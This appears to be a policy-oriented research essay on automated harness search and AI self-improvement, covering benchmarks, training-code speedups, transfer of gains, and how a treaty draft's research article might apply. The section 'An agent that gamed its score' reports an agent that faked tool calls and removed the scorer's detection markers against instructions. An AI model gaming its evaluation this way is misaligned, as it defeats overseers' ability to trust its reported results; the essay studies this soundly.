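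After 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent solved 50% of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports in Python projects, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which has programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search. It rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, which gives a better estimate of the gain. The changes were ordinary software engineering, such as letting the agent view files by line number, replace single strings instead of overwriting whole files, and make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best.

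The scores are dated. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, models have since saturated SWE-bench. Even in 2025, the system's best agent only roughly matched the best open-source agent that the benchmark's maintainers had checked, and commercial agents did better. The comparisons with reduced versions of the system are more useful today because they show how much self-editing contributed.

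| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent made all the edits, the system was a fixed improver like Meta Agent Search. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 when agents edited themselves. Self-editing seems to have helped only with a varied archive, because a version that edited itself but always started from the highest-scoring agent did no better than the fixed improver. Without an archive, one bad edit could damage the agent that had to make the next edit, and the system made almost no progress.

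There is also more direct evidence that the agent became a better editor. In the full system, 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the first agent made all the edits. But there were few runs. The 10-point gap on Polyglot amounts to five tasks, although two repeat runs of the full system gave similar results, and the SWE-bench score comes from a single run. That run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version without self-editing and the version without an archive cost about $10,000 each. With a larger budget, the version without self-editing might have closed some of the gap, though its gains had already levelled off.

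The gains on SWE-bench persisted after the model was replaced with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, the gap nearly disappeared with the new model, with the first agent scoring 35.6% and the best 36.8%. An old harness can therefore improve a new model's results substantially or hardly at all.

### An agent that gamed its score

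In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the model from faking its use of tools. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a made-up test run with passing results instead of running the tests. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the record of every real tool call. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the scorer counted that text as an imitated call.

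After two edits, one agent got a perfect score by removing the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still fake its tool calls, but the scorer could no longer detect the fakes. A more honest agent, whose predecessors had tried to detect fake calls and delete them from the output, scored 1.67 out of 2, so a search that returned the highest scorer would have chosen the agent that removed the marker code.

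The researchers hid the scorer from the agent. Cheating was more common when they left it visible, but hiding it wasn't enough to prevent cheating, because the scorer relied on records produced by code that the agent could edit. A secure test would have to collect those records outside the agent's code.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

Zhang and colleagues kept the archive and selection rule fixed to save compute, and noted that this might limit the system's acceleration. Some 2026 successors relax the restriction. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026), one frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plays text-based games through a harness, rewrites the harness, and rewrites the strategy for choosing which old version to start from and which new ones to keep. Before each round of edits, the model must state a predicted improvement and a result that would disprove the prediction.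 The code that runs the top level of rewriting never changes, and the system cannot alter its rewards or the division of tasks into search and test sets.

Zhou turned off the model's extended reasoning while it played and turned it on while it edited the harness, to separate the effect of a better harness from that of longer thinking. Progress through the games rose by 39 percentage points in BabyAI, 33 in Crafter, 25 in TextWorld and 15 in MiniHack. It did not rise in NLE, a version of the dungeon game NetHack. That game was too hard for the model, so the search had little useful feedback and no harness could make up for the ability the model lacked.

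These gains are relative to the first harness, so they combine the effects of ordinary harness editing and an editable strategy, and do not show that the editable strategy itself helps. The middling score of DGM-Hyperagents in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues does not show whether it helps either.

### Searches that speed up training

None of the systems above change the model's weights. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies a similar search to any program that a computer can score automatically, including code used to train models. An engineer supplies instructions, a working program and an evaluator. The system then picks earlier programs from a database, prompts Gemini models to suggest changes, runs the results and stores the promising ones. It uses a fast model to produce many ideas and a stronger model to produce occasional better ideas.

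One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel that multiplies large matrices during the training of Gemini itself. The hardware works on a large multiplication in smaller blocks, and the best way to split it depends on the chip. As *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains, AlphaEvolve received no description of the hardware and learned only from measured running times. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the split it found made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

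Speeding up a kernel can save no more than the share of training time that the kernel takes up. If this kernel did 1.23 times as much work per second, its running time fell by about 19%. For that to save 1% overall, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. The new kernel also does the same multiplications in less time, so it doesn't change the FLOP count of a training run. Under the MIRI draft, it would let a small undeclared cluster reach the FLOP limits sooner, but it would not let a run below those limits produce a more capable model.

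For a large developer, a 1% saving is still worth a lot of money, and Google DeepMind reports that the search took days rather than the weeks experts would have needed. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. It also reported that the payments firm Klarna had used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models while improving the model's quality. These are company claims, and the doubling is hard to interpret without knowing how efficient the original code was.

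Groups outside Google also use this method. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) applies the same kind of search to kernels for graphics chips, using a framework called OpenEvolve. Its score combines whether the code compiles, whether its output is correct and how fast it runs.

People still do a good deal of work to set up and correct these searches. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The search closed about half the gap in test error between a simple probe and the best one they had. The researchers usually built the test environment, tried a small search, found out why performance on held-out data lagged behind the optimized score, fixed that, and then ran a larger search.

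### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

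This is the developer's measurement of its own models, and the result depends heavily on how slow the starting code was. A search made the Gemini kernel 23% faster after experts had already tuned it. Code that can run 52 times faster must have started with a lot of waste. Even if the measurement is right, it does not mean that AI research has become 52 times faster, or that Anthropic can train Claude 52 times faster. The human figure also covers only a few hours of work, so it does not measure how much an expert could speed up the code in a month.

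The rise from 3 to 52 on a fixed task still shows a striking improvement by newer models in a clearly defined part of AI research, the part where a computer can check every attempt. But it does not show a closed loop, because Claude was speeding up the training of a small test model, not its own successor.

A second experiment by Anthropic came closer to open-ended research. Claude agents investigated how a weaker model could supervise the training of a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.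 The transfer problem matters most for compounding, because an improvement has to work on the next large model before that model can contribute further improvements.

### From better rollouts to new weights

A harness search can also affect the next model without changing any training code. Suppose the planning assistant answers 2% of the hardest questions correctly, and a better harness raises this to 10%. Collecting 10,000 correct rollouts now takes about 100,000 attempts instead of 500,000. The developer can then train the model on the correct rollouts, preferably with the harness's extra instructions removed, so that it learns to answer such questions without them. A new harness search can start from the improved model.

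Each part of this route already exists. Zelikman and colleagues cite STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on its own written reasoning after removing attempts with wrong answers. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes CPO, which runs a tree search over reasoning steps and trains the model to prefer the better ones. The model can then produce reasoning of similar quality in a single pass, with less computation. The system in *P^2O* does something similar with prompts found by GEPA.

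The training step can require little compute. If each of the 10,000 rollouts has 10,000 tokens and the model has 70 billion parameters, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. That is less than a two-thousandth of the $10^{23}$ FLOP that the MIRI draft would allow for further training of an existing model.

The filter is the weak point because, like DSPy's selection of demonstrations, it can let through right answers reached by bad reasoning. If a harness exploits flaws in its scorer, training on the rollouts scored as successful would build the same behaviour into the model's weights, where it would be harder to find than in a few lines of code.

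### Whether the loop can sustain itself

None of these experiments shows several generations of AI each speeding up the development of the next. The self-editing systems ran for a limited number of rounds on frozen models, and AlphaEvolve contributed a single small saving to Gemini. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the best available estimate of whether such a cycle could sustain itself.

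They ask whether AI progress could accelerate with no growth in human labour or training compute. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the compute needed for a given capability halves. Let $\dot{A}$ be the rate at which research adds to $A$, and let $C$ be the capability of AI models. An elasticity $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the percentage change in $Y$ when $X$ rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

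$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. It is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, because the easy discoveries are made first. The second term measures the feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI models more capable, and those models then find better algorithms.

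The threshold is 1 because, as $A$ grows, it has to increase by larger absolute amounts to keep the same percentage growth rate. Suppose the two terms add up to 0.6. When $A$ doubles, research adds to it about 1.5 times as fast, but it would have to add twice as fast to keep the same percentage rate. That rate therefore falls by about a quarter with each doubling. Automating all research would not prevent this if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

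To apply the condition to real models, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho and colleagues' common scale for models. They calculate that each additional point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since coding agents launched. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in productivity, well short of the 4-fold gain from 15%. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is probably not under way, but that the return has been rising and could cross the threshold soon.

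The 9% is the weakest part of the calculation because it depends on AI engineers' own reports of how much faster they work, which tend to be too high. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output from Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. If the reports behind the 9% are also too high, the loop is further from the threshold than estimated.

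The loop could also weaken as it runs. If models get much better at writing code but experiments still need the same chips, a larger share of research time will go to waiting for chips. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI could advance quickly at narrow optimization without getting better at other kinds of research. Anthropic's training-code task measures that kind of narrow skill. The company says a large gap remains in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, although it expects the gap to shrink.

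This estimate assumes that training compute stays constant, which makes it unusually relevant to a treaty that caps compute. A total below 1 would be only partly reassuring, because algorithmic efficiency would keep growing, though more slowly in percentage terms.

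## What the gains consist of and how far they carry over

If a harness raises the planning assistant's success rate on hard questions from 2% to 10%, the developer needs fewer attempts to collect correct rollouts for training, but could have collected them without the harness by making more attempts. A harness that produced correct answers to questions the assistant had never got right would help the next model more, because the training data would then contain something new. The average score can rise by the same amount in both cases. It can also rise because the search tried many candidates on the same tasks, in which case the gain may disappear on next month's questions.

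### Elicitation and expansion

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo et al., 2026) defines "elicitation" as more frequent success on tasks a system already sometimes solves, and "expansion" as success on tasks it never solved before. Some gains fit neither definition. On HotpotQA, for example, an exact-match scorer rejects "The Siberian Husky is larger than the Cirneco dell'Etna" because the answer key has only "Siberian Husky", so a harness that merely shortened the answer would raise the score. With this scorer, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 did worse than the 8-billion one, so the researchers switched to a scorer that accepts longer answers if they contain the right one and a language model confirms it.

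To separate elicitation from expansion, they use pass@k, the expected share of tasks that a system solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. Pass@k for a large $k$ measures coverage, meaning how many of the tasks are within reach at all. To estimate it, they run each task $n$ times, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the successes $c$. The estimated chance of solving that task at least once in $k$ attempts is

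$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and pass@k is the average of this over all the tasks. The ratio is the share of all possible selections of $k$ runs that contain no success. It is zero when there are fewer than $k$ failures to choose from.

Suppose the council runs its assistant eight times on each of four old questions. With the original harness, the assistant gets two of the questions right four times each and the other two right once each. With the optimized harness, it gets the first two right all eight times and never gets the other two right.

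| Attempts allowed ($k$) | Original harness | Optimized harness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 50% |
| 2 | 52% | 50% |
| 4 | 74% | 50% |
| 8 | 100% | 50% |

For $k = 4$, each easier question contributes $1 - 1/70$, or 0.99, to the original harness's average, and each harder one contributes $1 - 35/70$, or 0.5. The optimized harness is better for a resident who asks once, while the original is better for a developer who can check the answers and wants one correct rollout for every question.

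Zero successes do not prove that a system cannot do a task. If its true success rate is 1%, it will fail all 64 attempts slightly more than half the time. Very large values of $k$ also reward guessing. On the dataset that asks for one of 22 diseases, a program that picked at random would find the right one within 64 attempts about 95% of the time. Every system in the study also scored roughly 95% there, so the 64-attempt comparison on diseases is uninformative.

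### A small model against a larger one

Kim and colleagues used Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 5 as the proposer, to optimize a harness for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion parameters. They used the same three kinds of classification task as Lee and colleagues. They compared the smaller model in its optimized harness with the 120-billion-parameter version in the original harness, which simply puts labelled examples in the prompt. The clearest results come from LawBench, the dataset of criminal charges, with 100 test cases.

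| Model and harness | 1 attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20B, original | 18.9% | 53% |
| 20B, optimized | 44.0% | 56% |
| 120B, original | 28.0% | 60% |
| 120B, optimized | 38.7% | 59% |

With one attempt, the optimized small model beats the large one by 16.05 percentage points. The large model overtakes it at 11 attempts and leads by 4 points at 64. That 4-point lead amounts to four cases, so it could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the disappearance of the 16-point lead.

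The small model had solved 53 cases at least once with the original harness. With the optimized harness, it still solved 49 of these, no longer solved the other 4, and solved 7 new ones. The 49 cases account for 21.0 points of the 25.1-point rise in pass@1, so the optimized harness mainly elicited abilities the model already had.

Elicitation explains only part of the gain, though. The 7 new cases add 4.64 points, so the optimized harness solved them about two-thirds of the time on average, while the original had failed 64 times on each. A case with even a 5% success rate would have had a 96% chance of being solved at least once in 64 attempts, so luck can't explain all seven. The original had solved the 4 lost cases 13% of the time on average, and some of those losses are probably real too. On the chemistry dataset, by contrast, the 7 newly solved tasks were solved in less than 3% of attempts,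 so a few lucky runs could account for them, and 68 of the 100 tasks stayed unsolved.

Part of the coverage also comes from variety between attempts. The optimized harness normally rebuilds its store of examples for each attempt. Reusing a single store hardly changed pass@1 on LawBench but lowered coverage at 64 attempts to 53%, the same as with the original harness.

When the harness was optimized for the 120B model, the model's success rate rose by 11 points while its coverage fell by one case. This is a real but mild instance of the pattern in the invented example.

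### Hard questions and missing documents

In the classification tasks, the input is fixed, so the harness can only arrange it better. Kim and colleagues also tested two kinds of task in which the agent gathers information as it goes. On HotpotQA, they optimized harnesses for Qwen3-8B and compared them with Qwen3-32B in the original harness, running each of 300 questions 128 times.

The optimized small model did about as well as the large one over all the questions, but not on the hard ones. Judging by the percentages, there were 41 hard questions. The small model solved 29 of them at least once with the original harness, and 29 or 30 with the optimized harnesses from two separate searches. The large model solved 32. Another search, with more hard questions in the mix, raised the small model's pass@1 on the hard questions from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the large model's 59.5%, but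 the number it solved at least once stayed at 30.

A gap of two questions is weak evidence for a general limit. All 40 candidates from one search stayed below the large model on the hard questions at every number of attempts, which is slightly stronger evidence, but these candidates had a common origin and were tested on the same 41 questions. A different small model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored 89.0% with the optimized harness on the full set at 128 attempts, compared with 85.3% for the 120B version.

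Coverage did grow on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated applications. GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort solved 52 of what appear to be 63 hard tasks at least once with the original harness, and 56 and 58 with the harnesses from two searches. At high reasoning effort, it also solved 58 with the original harness.

One HotpotQA question shows how expansion can happen. Answering it required an article about George Litto, the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness reworded the question for its second search and never found the article in 128 runs. The optimized harness instead searched for the linking name that the first search had turned up. It found the article in 125 of 128 runs and answered correctly in 122. The model could evidently already read the article and answer the question. In the planning assistant, a second search for "fence" after the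 first had returned only hedges would work in the same way. This kind of expansion depends on existing information that the old harness failed to fetch.

### Better design or more attempts

A search over harnesses uses many rollouts, which an engineer could instead use to retry each task. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made this comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the 89 command-line tasks. They allowed every method five attempts per task and averaged the results over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. They searched with Agentic Harness Engineering, which edits predefined components, and started from a bare harness with a single command-line tool.

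The methods in the table ran under two conditions. In one, the model had to judge its own work without any test results. In the other, the tasks' own tests showed whether each attempt had succeeded.

| Method | Without tests: success rate of the final answer | With tests: solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2% | – |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
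| One harness improved for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Searching for a shared harness came last both with and without tests. Without tests, it lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%, presumably because the model misjudged its own failures and built its mistakes into the harness. With tests, the improved harness succeeded on 69.7% of single attempts, barely above the original's 67.6%, so most of its apparent gain came from making several attempts.

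The comparison somewhat understates the value of harness search. Retries with tests help only where a test exists at the time of use, and the council has no answer key for a resident's new question. A good harness, once found, can serve thousands of later questions with no extra attempts. The more relevant experiment therefore measures the harness on new tasks. Wang and colleagues searched on 45 of the tasks, chose the best harness with 10 more and tested it on the remaining 34. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 gained nothing and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4, so the average stayed at 63.2%. With so few test tasks and only two runs of each, the experiment could miss a gain of several points, and five rounds is a short search. But the experiment does not support the idea that the search found a generally better design.

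Wang and colleagues suggest that a harness can add little on Terminal-Bench because a command line and a basic prompt already suffice for most of the tasks the models can solve. The gains were much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games. The agent receives no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. On the 25 public games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3% when it could only revise its play and 77.5% when it could also rewrite its own memory, skills and tools during the game. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 21.1% to 38.2%.

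The agents wrote small programs, such as one that compares successive frames of the game to see what an action changed. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8% to 100%. Memory alone raised Claude's average to 59.3%, so the skills and tools added another 18 points. Results on individual games were erratic, and scores fell on a few. Each improvement also applies to only one game. This is closer to taking notes and building tools for that game than to finding a design that works everywhere, which was the goal of the Terminal-Bench experiment.

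### Overfitting to the search tasks

A harness that improves performance on the tasks used in the search may reduce it on others. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, ran Meta-Harness with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 100 software tasks. The new harness scored 2.0 points higher on those tasks but 4.1 points lower (down from 73.2% to 69.0%) on DeepSWE, a different software benchmark of 113 tasks.

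They split the change into recoveries and regressions. Let $p_0$ be the original success rate, $r$ the share of former failures that the new harness turns into successes, and $q$ the share of former successes that it turns into failures. The net change is

$$\Delta = (1-p_0)\,r - p_0\,q$$

On DeepSWE, Meta-Harness recovered 12.7% of all runs and broke 16.8%, which gives $r \approx 0.47$ and $q \approx 0.23$. The harness fixed almost half of the failures but still made the agent worse, because there were far more successes to break. With the same $r$ and $q$ but an original success rate of 40%, it would have gained about 19 points. Searches that start from a weak harness can therefore produce large gains through changes that would make a strong one worse. The formula attributes every changed outcome to the harness, but two runs of the same harness would also differ on some tasks, so the true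 $r$ and $q$ are probably lower.

This is weaker evidence against Meta-Harness than it appears, because Xia and colleagues tested only one candidate in their Meta-Harness search, compared with about 60 in a typical run by Lee and colleagues. The result can show that a proposer's edits fit the source tasks too closely, but not what a full search would have found.

TransHarness compares a successful and a failed run of the same task, then writes a rule that specifies when to step in and what question the agent should check. Under an early rule, the agent had to run the existing tests and fix any failures. A reviewing model narrowed this to failures caused by the agent's own change, since fixing unrelated ones could break working code. The system then replays the rules against old runs of other tasks and drops any rule that would step in almost always, or more often in successful runs than in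 failed ones.

TransHarness gained 3.2 points on DeepSWE, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 8.8. In the three repeat runs, the gains were 6.2, 3.5 and 0 points. Its best result on Terminal-Bench was a gain of 5.6 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 12.4. Both intervals include zero, so the method may not help at all on a full benchmark. Its lower token use is better established. It used 133 million tokens to build and check the rules, compared with 798 million for the single Meta-Harness candidate, because it replayed old runs instead of making new ones. Neither figure includes the tokens used in the 300 runs that supplied the original record.

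The number of source tasks seems to matter, but the evidence is weak. Harnesses built from 25 and 50 tasks lowered the DeepSWE score by 3.2 and 2.4 points, while those built from 75 and 100 tasks raised it by 1.2 and 3.2. Differences of this size are within the noise, and the settings also changed between the smaller sets and the full one. *HarnessCompass* (2026) measures a narrower kind of transfer more precisely. It searches on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tests the result on the other 450, which are new tasks of the same kind.

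### New datasets and different builders

Kim and colleagues traced one failure of transfer to a single line of code. They moved the optimized harness from the three classification datasets to three new ones, with labelled examples from each. On Banking77, which sorts bank customers' messages into 77 categories, the optimized harness did much worse than the original. Its code picked a prompt according to the number and length of the labels, and for Banking77 it picked one that allowed several labels, which suits criminal cases with more than one charge. When a customer wrote, "I need a new card and I live in the United States," the model answered with two categories, one about ordering a card and one about supported countries, but the dataset allows only one.

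On Banking77, the optimized harness trailed the original by 10 points at four attempts, where guessing contributes little. At four attempts it also trailed by about 3 points on financial filings and 4 on emotions in short messages, although it had been slightly ahead on both at a single attempt. Lee and colleagues had reported a small average gain for their own harness on nine new datasets, so the result depends on which assumptions a particular search writes into the code, where an engineer can at least look for them.

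Some harnesses do part of the model's work themselves. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes harnesses that AI models built for GPT-5.4 mini. The strongest ones turned regularities in the benchmark into explicit procedures, and some extracted the facts from a question and then computed the answer with ordinary code. Harnesses built by stronger models gave much larger gains than those the small model built for itself. So a gain with a frozen model can come partly from the ability of a stronger model, which wrote a program that works only on problems of that form.

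### Whether the search pays for itself

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* tested how well Meta Agent Search uses its archive by varying which agents the proposer sees. When the proposer saw every earlier agent, as in Hu and colleagues' work, the agents selected by the search averaged 52.2% on test questions across four benchmarks and three runs. The average was 55.9% when the proposer saw only the seven agents in the starting library, so that each proposal ignored all the previous ones, and 55.2% when it saw the seven best agents so far. The best starting agent scored 49.0%. The search therefore did better when the proposer saw none of its previous proposals than when it saw all of them, which fits Lee and colleagues' later finding that a record of code and scores, without execution traces, was no better than independent attempts.

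The agents also tended to succeed on the same questions, particularly when the search built on the best earlier agents. If the agents had been good at different things, the council could have kept several and sent each question to the most suitable one. The searches that ignored earlier designs produced agents that, taken together, succeeded on the most questions.

A search has a fixed cost, and the agent it finds often costs more per question than a simple one. Let $C_0$ be the cost of the search. Suppose the old agent costs $c$ per question and answers a share $a$ correctly, and the new one costs $c'$ and answers a share $a'$ correctly. The cost per correct answer becomes equal after $n$ questions, where

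$$n = \frac{C_0}{c\,\dfrac{a'}{a} - c'}$$

If the denominator is zero or negative, the search never recovers its cost by this measure. Suppose a search costs \$30 and raises the planning assistant's accuracy from 64% to 80%, while the cost per question rises from 1 cent to 1.1 cents. The council would break even after 20,000 questions. If the cost per question rose to 1.3 cents instead, the council would never break even.

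In the experiments, the break-even point came at about 15,000 questions on two datasets, one testing reading comprehension and the other covering many subjects. It was never reached on the other two. This measure suits tasks where someone can easily spot and discard a wrong answer. It undervalues accuracy where a mistake is expensive, such as when a resident builds a wall following bad advice. The cost of a search would matter little to a developer looking for a better general-purpose agent.

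### Newer models and the ARC-AGI-3 gap

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) hypothesizes that, in coding agents, much of what a harness supplied to older models is now in the weights. Developers now train models to decide what to try next, recover from a failed step and judge when to stop, all of which a specialized harness used to handle. If so, a strong model in a basic harness should catch up with a weaker model in an elaborate one. The Polyglot result for the Darwin Gödel Machine, where a newer model erased nearly all of the evolved harness's lead, fits this hypothesis.

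Training the next model on a harness's successes may transfer only part of the harness's advantage and leave the rest in its code. Gai (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, trained small models on the traces of a harness and found that they did significantly worse than the harness. A proof helps explain why. Suppose each by-law in a collection cites several others, and the task is to determine whether a trail of citations leads from one by-law to another. A harness can look up one by-law at a time, keep a list of those it has reached and continue for as long as necessary. A single pass through a neural network has a fixed number of layers, so if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no such pass can solve the problem for collections of every size. The proof covers only a single pass, though, and a model that reasons at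 length in writing makes many, so it may recover part of the difference without a harness.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports the largest recent gap between two harnesses. GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, scored 62.7% on the benchmark's semi-private games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of losing them.

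The two headline scores come from different settings for reasoning effort. At the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and the Provider Adapter run cost less, about \$17,300 compared with \$26,100. At the low setting, they were 17.5% and 98.0%. When its earlier reasoning was kept, the model did nearly as well at the low setting as at the maximum. Without that reasoning, it presumably had to work out much of the game again at every move.

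The gap does not show that an automated search produced it. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described how staff reviewed failed games by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and noticed that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Turning on retained reasoning and automatic summaries raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the output to about a sixth. People found and fixed the fault, using features already in OpenAI's products. A coding agent with access to the same logs might have found it too, but OpenAI and ARC Prize do not report any such search.

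The fix restored the conditions under which OpenAI's models were trained, so it elicited an ability they already had, in the everyday sense of the word. We don't know whether it also counts as elicitation under the pass@k definition, because the published scores don't include repeated attempts at each game. The scores do show that testing a model in one harness can badly underestimate its performance in another.

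### Pricing a harness in training compute

Because policy proposals often set limits on training compute, it would help to know how much training a better harness is worth. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt. They defined the compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement as the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. If $P(C)$ is the performance of a plain model trained with compute $C$, and $P_e(C)$ is its performance with enhancement $e$, the gain $g$ satisfies

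$$P(g\,C) = P_e(C)$$

A review of tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing between several answers, and methods of generating data found that most of the enhancements were worth more than a 5-fold increase in training compute on the relevant benchmark, and some more than 20-fold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Taken at face value, a 20-fold gain would let a model trained at the MIRI draft's ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP perform as well on that benchmark as one trained with $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. However, the estimates did not come from new experiments, and most of the enhancements predate models that reason at length by default.

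How much a harness is worth also depends on the test, which a single multiplier doesn't show. On LawBench, the optimized harness was worth more than the step from the 20B model to the 120B model with one attempt, but less with 64. On hard HotpotQA questions, it was worth less than the step from 8B to 32B with any number of attempts. A harness that fetches a missing document may have no finite equivalent in training, if the fact is too obscure for any amount of training to have stored it.

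Newer work on training algorithms measures the gain by experiment and lets it vary with scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes training a small version of GPT-2 (about 165 million parameters) with and without particular innovations and comparing the compute needed to reach the same prediction error. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest savings grow with scale, and they replace the fixed multiplier with a function $f(C)$, so that the new algorithm with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old one with compute $C$. These experiments concern pre-training. The closest equivalent for harnesses comes from Kim and colleagues, who compare each optimized system directly with a larger model or with more reasoning effort.

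It is also unclear how several gains combine. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a "purported" threefold yearly increase in effective training compute from post-training enhancements, and multiplies it by another growth estimate of 25-fold a year to get 75-fold. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* warns that the measure has problems and calls for experiments on how enhancements combine. In the planning assistant, a date filter and a final check against the passages might each help as much as a 5-fold increase in training compute. If both mainly catch answers based on repealed by-laws, using them together would help little more than a 5-fold increase, far less than the 25-fold that multiplying them would suggest.

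## Whether the wording of research restrictions covers improvements found by AI

On some tasks, a better harness improves performance as much as a large increase in training compute, but it adds nothing to the model's FLOP count. Counting the search as training would make little difference. A typical search by Lee and colleagues would use at most about sixty evaluations of 10 million tokens each. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that takes about $8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, at the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token. This is less than a hundredth of the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) left unchanged in May. The draft can therefore apply to such a search only through Article VIII, which restricts research.

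The article has two draft wordings, one in the paper by Scher and colleagues and the other in *Article VIII* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* acknowledges that the drafters of the website version are not well versed in international law and expect experts to draft the real treaty. Those experts would have to decide how to handle the gaps described below.

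### Two wordings of Article VIII

| | Paper | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification, with methods for training general-purpose systems as one example | Methods used to create frontier models, plus four other categories |
| Effect needed | For training methods, a significant gain in capability or a dramatic saving in compute | For methods of creating models, any gain in capability or efficiency |
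| Specific applications | Exempt if they do not advance general abilities | No exemption |
| Who has the duty | States, for themselves and for every entity in their jurisdiction | The same |

The website version does not cover a better harness for a frozen model, although it looks like the broader of the two because it mentions the efficiency of "AI development, deployment, or use". A better harness does make a model more efficient to use, but the improvement must also concern the methods used to create frontier models. The definition of that term in *Article II* excludes methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, and gives prompting as an example.

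The same definition also includes data generation, however. If a developer uses the harness to collect correct rollouts and trains its next model on them, the harness becomes part of a method for creating a model, and an improvement to it could count as restricted research. Whether the improvement is restricted would therefore depend on what the developer does with the harness's output.

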